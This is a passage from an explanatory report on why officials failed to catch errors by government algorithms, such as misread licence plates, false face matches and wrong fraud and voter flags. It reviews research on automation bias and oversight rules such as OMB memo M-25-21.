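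In most of the other cases, evidence of the error existed, but officials did not always have it at hand. The San Francisco sergeant had the licence plate in front of him, the bail court had the criminal record in its packet, and the judges' chambers could look up any decision they cited. In Fargo and Texas, someone had to ask another organisation, such as a bank or the state's licensing department. Michigan's investigators would often have needed an employer's payroll records.

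Telling staff to read more carefully could therefore help them catch an error in a licence plate or a quotation, but it would not have given a detective Lipps's bank records. Asking for records was sometimes easy, as officials in Potter County, Texas, found when they checked licence records.

### Checks that repeated the error

If one officer misses one error in ten and a colleague working from separate evidence also misses one in ten, together they miss one in 100. But if the colleague works from the same misleading evidence, he may miss nearly every error the officer missed, so the pair may still miss almost one in ten.

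Most of the policing cases fit this explanation. The San Francisco dispatcher looked up the incorrect plate number from the camera, and Detroit's witnesses chose from line-ups that contained a face the software had picked for its resemblance to the suspect. The Fargo detective compared Lipps's features with the suspect's after the software had done so. Some Michigan staff also repeated the software's work by applying the same rules.

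Such a check can be worse than none, because a judge may take it for separate evidence of guilt.

This explanation does not fit Washington, where nobody at the district rechecked the arithmetic. It also does not fit the court orders, which did not go through the usual review, or the Texas secretary of state's office, which sent out the flags without checking them.

### Responsibility shared between people

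Shared responsibility is the most common explanation across the cases. Sergeant Kim assumed that a colleague had read the plate, and Fargo's detectives assumed that a neighbouring department had searched with the bank images. The federal agency behind the voter flags let the states decide how to use them, and Texas left the investigation to its counties. In the San Francisco bail hearing, the prosecutor told the judge that the score matched his file.

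Several people handle nearly every public decision, including the correct ones, so their number is weak evidence of what caused a wrong one. In Allegheny, by contrast, the same screener took the call, could open the family's records and recommended whether to investigate, and the wrong scores did relatively little damage. That may have been because one person saw all the evidence, or because the records were easy to open.

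Whether each person knows what the others have checked probably matters more than how many people take part. If Officer Esparza had said over the radio that the photograph of the plate was illegible, two people could still have shared the work safely.

### Time and incentives

Lack of time explains the arrests poorly. Williams was arrested about ten months after the face search that picked him out, and Kim stopped behind Denise Green's car at a red light. Time pressure is more plausible where officials handle many cases, as in bail hearings, hotline calls and Michigan's fraud reviews, but how long they spent on the wrong outputs is unknown. The clearest evidence of rushing comes from the VA's contract reviews, though nobody has linked a system error to the deadlines for those reviews.

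An explanation based on incentives fits more of the cases. In several places, agreeing with the system took less effort than disagreeing. An Allegheny screener needed a supervisor's approval to disregard a flag, Michigan's rules required a fraud finding when a claimant did not reply, and Texas told counties to remove voters who did not answer. A detective who already has a name and a witness also has less reason to keep looking.

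The people who found the errors often had something to lose from them. They included benefit claimants, a prisoner, voters, a defendant's lawyer and the parties to two lawsuits. The bail error helped the defendant, and it became known only after a killing. Mathematica, the contractor in Washington, was an exception because it reported its own mistake.

Research gives this explanation some support. In *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) examined 35 systematic reviews of artificial intelligence in government and concluded that making officials accountable for their decisions seems to reduce some effects of automation bias. The conclusion is tentative because they found surprisingly little research on automation bias in public administration.

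### Why the cases cannot give a failure rate

Errors that officials catch seldom become public. When an officer notices that a plate differs from the alert and drives on, there is usually no lawsuit or news report. A collection of public cases therefore consists almost entirely of errors that officials missed, however good they are at catching them.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 errors in each of two counties. Officials in the first county catch 9,500 of them, and 2 percent of the 500 they miss become public. Officials in the second catch 5,000, and 0.2 percent of the 5,000 they miss become public. Both counties have ten known cases, although officials in the second missed ten times as many errors. To calculate how often officials miss errors, we would need to know how many the system made and how many the officials caught.

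Also, only some missed errors become public. An error that anyone can check, such as a false quotation, is easier to prove than a fault in secret code. The table therefore probably understates how often officials lack independent evidence, because the errors hardest for officials to detect are also hard for everyone else.

The Allegheny research avoids much of this problem, unlike Michigan's reversal rates. Other agencies could copy its method by recalculating a random sample of outputs and comparing what officials did when the output was right and when it was wrong.

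### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Green argues that people cannot reliably do the job that oversight policies give them. The 41 documents he examines include 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight sets of guidance and ten documents about criminal-justice risk scores or the Allegheny tool. They come from many countries and take three approaches, all of which Green considers inadequate.

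Twenty documents restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Green objects that most disputed public algorithms already leave the final decision to a person. An agency can also satisfy such a law by having an employee approve whatever the software produces.

Fourteen of the rules emphasise the official's discretion to disagree with the algorithm. Green cites experiments in which people accepted inaccurate recommendations and rejected accurate ones. In London, police using live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches correct as actually were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but Green writes that they frequently do so to detain people the tool recommended releasing.

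The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green finds that they commonly require officials to be able to override the tool, understand it, and weigh other information. He argues that the authority to override a tool is not enough to make officials override it well, and that explanations of a tool's output can make people trust wrong recommendations more. Automation bias also persists after training.

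Green also objects that oversight policies make faulty tools seem safe and shift blame to the people who use them. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a risk score in sentencing partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. Green points out that a score cannot improve decisions if it never changes any. After Williams's arrest, Detroit's police chief said, "it wasn't facial recognition that failed. What failed was a horrible investigation." Green replies that the chief and the vendors had chosen to use the technology.

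The argument about blame is persuasive, but it does not excuse the detectives. Williams's arrest required both a false match and a poor investigation, and either the department's leaders or its detectives could have prevented it.

Much of Green's evidence about ability concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, and it is weaker for some other kinds of error. He reasons that agencies adopt algorithms because algorithms predict better than people, so asking people to correct the predictions gives them a harder task than they had before. That reasoning does not apply to reading a plate or looking up a quotation, since someone who is bad at predicting crime can still tell a 3 from a 7. The sergeant failed because he never compared the plate with the algorithm's reading, not because he lacked the ability.

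Green acknowledges that Allegheny's staff overrode many errors, but cites other research in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse. The Allegheny result shows that useful oversight is possible when staff have other evidence, but it does not refute his claim about most systems.

### Institutional review before adoption

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it for important decisions. The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable. Green thinks police use of facial recognition is unacceptable, no matter how accurate it becomes. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is.

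If a decision needs little discretion and the tool is trustworthy, the tool could do most of the work. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In mixed cases, people should decide without the tool unless experiments show that it improves their decisions. Those experiments would first involve members of the public, then the officials who would use the tool.

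The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

This process might have stopped Michigan's fraud rules, because judging intent requires discretion and reviewers could have read in the rules that silence counted as fraud. A realistic trial in San Francisco might have shown that neither the officers who received an alert nor the officer who made the stop was reading the plate. Green's ban on police facial recognition would have prevented all three false-match arrests in the table.

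Approval before adoption would be less useful against faults that appear later or are hidden in the code. Allegheny's tool passed a test with historical data just before the live queries returned false zeros. In Washington, outside economists had reviewed the method, but the mistake was in the program. Green also calls for monitoring after adoption, which might have found the Allegheny fault. City council members, however, would be no better able than school officials to find a programming error.

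### Experiments on automation bias in the Netherlands

Some experiments do not support the idea that officials defer to machines. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments based on the dismissal of Sarah Wysocki, the Washington teacher whose low value-added score outweighed her excellent ratings from classroom observations.

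Participants played members of a Dutch school board and chose which of three new teachers would not have her contract renewed. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation and a score predicting future performance. The scores were 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation. Some participants were told that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others were told that human experts had. Both groups read that the scores were 95 percent accurate.

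If people trusted machines more than experts, more of them would have dropped the lowest-scoring teacher when the score came from an algorithm.

| Date | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the experts' score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

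The differences among citizens were small enough to be due to chance. Civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the experts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this to a scandal that had brought down the Dutch government the month before. Tax officials had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud.

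The experiments are good evidence that people do not automatically prefer a machine's advice to an expert's. They are weaker evidence about whether people catch a machine's errors, because the task had no correct answer and participants saw the score and the contrary evaluation side by side. In Texas, by contrast, the state's list of flagged voters did not include the licence records that could contradict it. The participants also had no experience with the scoring system, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that people may defer more after repeatedly using a system that works well.

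The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. For some participants, the lowest-scoring teacher had a Moroccan surname instead of a typical Dutch one. Among citizens of Dutch descent, 12.3 percent followed the score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.6 percent followed it against the Dutch one. The source of the score made no significant difference. The pattern reversed among civil servants, at 5.0 percent for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.3 percent for the Dutch one.

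The result among citizens is fragile because it meets the usual standard for statistical significance only in a test that assumes the direction of the effect in advance (p = 0.042, against 0.083 without that assumption). The civil servants may have been more alert to discrimination after the scandal or wanted to appear fair in a survey by a government-run panel.

If officers do accept matches more readily when they fit a stereotype, this could help explain why most people known to have been wrongly arrested after a face match are Black. But the software's higher error rates for Black people or the makeup of police databases could produce the same pattern. The known arrests are not enough to tell these causes apart.

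### Whether to let people intervene at all

Zerilli and colleagues recommend giving people and machines the tasks each does better. Where a system clearly outperforms people at a task, they would effectively bar officials from changing its output, because doing so could make the results worse.

That advice depends on the system working as it did when someone measured its performance. In Allegheny, a ban on overrides would have made the false zeros much more harmful, because staff could not have overridden the score based on the family's records. A better compromise might discourage overrides based only on a hunch but allow them when an official can identify a wrong fact. Allegheny's staff would not always have met that standard, because they responded to troubling records without knowing that the score was wrong.

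Reviewers also find it hard to stay attentive. Zerilli and colleagues discuss designs that force users to stop and think. These may reduce overreliance, but users tend to dislike them. In simulated trials, warning judges that a risk tool was not very accurate also seemed to help. Wisconsin already requires written warnings with its risk scores, but a general warning does not identify which scores are wrong.

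In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) still describe "a dearth of research and guidance" on what oversight should look like in practice. They cite a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues as evidence that a wrong recommendation influences people less if they make their own judgement first. This supports the order used in Allegheny, where screeners took the call before generating the score.

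### Federal rules on high-impact AI

The main federal rules are in the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on rights or safety. The definition can apply whether or not a person makes the final decision.

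Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

- test it before use
- assess its likely effects, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop it
- monitor its performance and any harm
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- collect feedback from users and the public

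M-25-21 would not have directly governed any decision in the table, because it covers federal executive agencies and all of these decisions were made by state and local officials or judges. It comes closest to applying to SAVE, the federal system behind the voter flags. But M-25-21's definition of AI excludes software if people wrote all the rules that determine its behaviour, so SAVE is not covered if it only looks up and compares records by fixed rules. The definition would also have excluded Michigan's if-then fraud rules, even if a federal agency had used them.

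The seven practices would still have helped if agencies had applied them to these systems. A test with honest claimants who lost their jobs in the middle of a quarter would have exposed the problem with how Michigan's system averaged wages. A test with recently naturalised citizens could have exposed SAVE's outdated records. Monitoring live data could have found Allegheny's false zeros.

The practices would have helped less with misread plates and false face matches. San Francisco already trained its officers to compare the plate with the alert, and an appeal comes too late for someone held at gunpoint. The memorandum requires "suitable" human oversight but does not specify what evidence an officer needs beyond a match.

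Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the practices or stop using the systems. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress and found that some had complied, some had reclassified systems or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. FedScoop listed the Labor Department, NASA and the VA among those that had met the requirements.

Reclassifying a system may be legitimate. The Office of Management and Budget lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects, but lets an official explain in writing why a particular use does not meet the definition. This leaves agencies considerable room for judgement. FedScoop found in 2025 that their methods for identifying high-impact AI varied in complexity. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a required practice if following it would increase overall risk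 or unacceptably impede critical operations, and limited pilot projects are exempt.

Completing the seven practices does not show that officials catch errors. An agency could test a tool, train its staff and provide an appeal without measuring how often the staff reject a wrong output.

### Washington State's facial recognition law

A 2020 Washington State law allows state and local agencies to use facial recognition in some circumstances, but high-impact decisions must be "subject to meaningful human review", according to Green. The law also requires an assessment of the technology before use. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban quote a similar requirement for human review from a 2022 Colorado law.

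Of the errors in the table, this law could have applied only to the three false face matches, and only if they had happened in Washington. Whether it would have prevented the arrests depends on what "meaningful" review requires. In all three cases, officers with the authority to reject the match reviewed it, and in the two Detroit cases they also obtained a witness identification. If meaningful review requires only a trained person who can reject the match, the arrests might well have gone ahead.

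The law could have prevented all three if it also required evidence that does not depend on the suspect's appearance. Detroit's rules after the Williams settlement come closer to this. An officer, a supervisor or a judge can check whether an application includes such evidence more easily than whether someone's review was meaningful.

An accuracy test would help less, because even accurate software can return lookalikes.

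### *Rethinking the Loop* and people outside the agency

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban wrote their guide for public benefit programmes, and agencies have no duty to follow it. De Liban had represented the Arkansas recipients whose home care the state cut. The guide extends oversight beyond the official who makes each decision to the people subject to that decision, the staff who use the system and the developers who build it.

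Several of its recommendations address errors in the table. One is that staff should see the original data as well as the system's interpretation of it. In Michigan, showing an employer's quarterly total beside the weekly average would have made clear that nobody had reported those weekly wages. In San Francisco, however, the bail court already had the original record.

The guide also recommends listening to the people affected, who can recognise a record that is not theirs. A naturalised citizen knows that a noncitizen flag is wrong. The Texas counties that wrote to flagged voters already relied on this, but a voter who missed the letter could lose their registration. As a partial remedy in benefits cases, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that an agency consider presuming an applicant qualifies when it cannot provide timely oversight. An election office could similarly leave a flagged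 voter's registration in place until someone had checked the licence records. This would prevent much of the harm, though it would not find the error sooner.

Other recommendations could reveal patterns that no caseworker can see in a single file. Agencies would record when and how staff depart from a system's recommendations, and managers would investigate if those departures suddenly dropped. Dashboards would show unusual surges in notices. With these measures, Michigan's managers might have questioned the rise in fraud findings earlier, and Allegheny's researchers might have noticed that staff were investigating many families with surprisingly low scores.

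Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also want staff to see which factors the system used in a decision and how it weighted them. Green's evidence on explanations is a reason for caution. The guide acknowledges that unnecessary explanations can do harm and recommends trying different kinds. A list of inputs seems safer than a persuasive account of why the system is right, because staff can check each input against a record.

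Oversight takes staff and time, and Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban write that its cost will probably offset some of the savings agencies expect from automation. They also recommend access to technical experts who do not work for the vendor. Of the guide's proposals, this is the most likely to have exposed Washington's programming error, provided the experts could run the calculation themselves.
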